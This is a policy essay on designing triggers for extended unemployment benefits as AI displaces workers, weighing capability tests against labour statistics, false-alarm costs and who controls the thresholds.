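Tests of what AI can do may give earlier warning than labour statistics. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of AI forecasts, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that safety measures respond to capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies for workers, they write, can wait for observed effects such as displacement, lower wages and changes in productivity.

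There are good reasons not to tie the start of income support to AI test scores. In spring 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October that models had reached 94% by September. A benefit tied to that test would have begun while unemployment was close to 4%. Leading tests also often stop being informative within two years, and models may have seen the questions in training.

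But waiting for observed effects works only if those effects arrive gradually. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that sudden displacement could overwhelm the usual programmes, and that governments need years to build benefit systems and make room in their budgets. Capability results are therefore more useful for triggering preparations than payments. For example, if AI agents began completing projects that take people several weeks, states could run a stress test and hire surge staff. If displacement never followed, the government would have lost only the cost of preparing.

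Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires", because AI has passed many milestones without much change in policy and officials cannot foresee the right response to each one. They do want explicit triggers for reassessment. London's flood planners similarly hold scheduled reviews of their indicators that lead to decisions. Reassessment is sensible for complicated choices such as limits on layoffs, but the argument against automatic triggers is weaker for unemployment benefits, where the right response is already fairly clear.

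### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering a threshold catches more crises in time but also starts the programme when there is no crisis. The half-point rule in the 2025 bill closely resembles a recession indicator developed by the economist Claudia Sahm, which signalled a recession in the summer of 2024 when none came. Had the bill been law, every state would have started paying 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits. About 1.5 million Americans had been out of work for more than 26 weeks at the time, so even if all of them had claimed $450 a week for all 13 weeks, the false alarm would have cost about $9 billion.

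Suppose a false alarm costs $10 billion, and a missed alarm costs the $60 billion that a prompt launch would have gained. A low threshold catches 95% of severe displacement in time but gives a false alarm in 20% of the years without it. A high threshold catches 70% and gives a false alarm in 2% of those years. The percentages are invented. If p is the chance that severe displacement begins in a given year, the expected yearly losses in billions of dollars are:

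- low threshold: p × 0.05 × 60 + (1 − p) × 0.20 × 10
- high threshold: p × 0.30 × 60 + (1 − p) × 0.02 × 10

| Chance of severe displacement in a year | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 3.8 |

The low threshold is better once the chance exceeds about 11%, because a missed alarm costs six times as much as a false one. At that point, nearly two-thirds of its alarms are false. A government that chose a low threshold would need to explain this in advance, because voters and journalists would see a programme that was usually wrong.

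Reducing the cost of a false alarm matters as much as improving the forecast. If a false alarm cost $5 billion, the low threshold would be better from about 6%. Extended benefits keep that cost down because they go only to people who are out of work, many of whom need the money in an ordinary recession too. Permanent payments to everyone would make false alarms far more expensive. This is why the stepped design in the 2025 bill makes sense. It starts with 13 weeks on weak evidence and reaches 52 only when unemployment is high.

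### Recession or lasting change?

Most job losses from AI may happen during recessions. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found a similar pattern for routine work, such as clerical and factory jobs, since the mid-1980s. This is probably because companies put off reorganising while they are busy and do it when sales fall. But many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in any recession, so automation may not explain the whole pattern. Office work could also follow a different pattern, particularly if AI produces a boom.

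If the pattern holds, a trigger based on unemployment from any cause would cover much of the displacement, while one based only on AI would require separating AI job losses from others when they are hardest to tell apart. The Economic Policy Institute raises similar concerns about a stand-alone AI programme, which would need its own eligibility rules and could depend on Congress for repeated renewal.

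A trigger based only on unemployment cannot distinguish temporary job losses from lasting ones. In an ordinary recession, output falls with employment, whereas lasting displacement could combine high unemployment with record output. A government might therefore switch to longer-term support if unemployment stayed above 8% for 18 months while GDP was above its previous peak.

The United States met that test in 2011. Unemployment was about 9% and output had passed its 2007 level, but the labour market eventually recovered, with unemployment down to 5% by late 2015. A government using the test would have begun to redesign its welfare system for a permanent change that wasn't happening. Adding the job-finding rate to the test would not have helped much, since that was also very low in 2011. The test is better suited to opening a review than to starting permanent payments.

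Longer unemployment benefits can support people while AI's effects remain uncertain, but not indefinitely. Under the 2025 bill, someone laid off in January 2028 would run out of benefits by mid-2029, when unemployment in the extreme scenario is still rising. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe 2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other responses. Congress could set a legal deadline for deciding on them, such as a vote within six months of the 6.5% step, so that it decides before the first claimants run out of benefits.

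### Who sets the number, and who can move it

Elected legislators should set the thresholds, because choosing one means deciding how to balance false alarms against missed ones. Statisticians should measure the indicator, and neither group should be able to change the result easily. The 2025 bill partly addresses this by using the average of the latest three months of published unemployment data, according to its text on congress.wiki. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd month but adds some delay.

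States have more influence over the insured rate than over the ordinary unemployment rate, because they decide who qualifies for benefits, while the ordinary rate comes from a federal survey. A state that makes claiming harder lowers its insured rate without anyone finding a job. Federal rules can have the same effect. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports a plan to make claimants search for more jobs each week. The aim may be to get people back to work faster, but if some lose their benefits instead, the insured rate would fall and extra weeks of benefits would start later.

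National politicians can still put pressure on the people who run that survey. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. There is no evidence that anyone has altered the unemployment rate, but a trigger worth tens of billions of dollars would give future presidents another reason to care about it. Published methods and a second indicator from a different source, such as payroll records, would make interference easier to spot.

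If tests or estimates of "AI-driven" job losses triggered taxes or limits on layoffs, AI companies would have an incentive to avoid the trigger. A company could tune a model to a test or dispute the cause of each layoff. Sarma and colleagues want evaluators outside the AI companies to keep secret sets of test questions and write new ones regularly. Anthropic reserves the measures most costly to AI companies, such as new levies and control of the pace of displacement, for unemployment of 10% or above. Its reasons include the risk of holding back useful technology, but a legislature should choose those thresholds itself.

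Automatic triggers can fail, as the World Bank's pandemic insurance did. Discretion also lets Congress provide help that no existing trigger covers, as it did in 2020 when it paid the self-employed. But the history of Extended Benefits shows the risk of making people wait for Congress to act. Congress could let the basic weeks of benefits start and stop by formula, and keep the power to add more or end them early by a vote, so that unemployed people would still be paid if it failed to agree.
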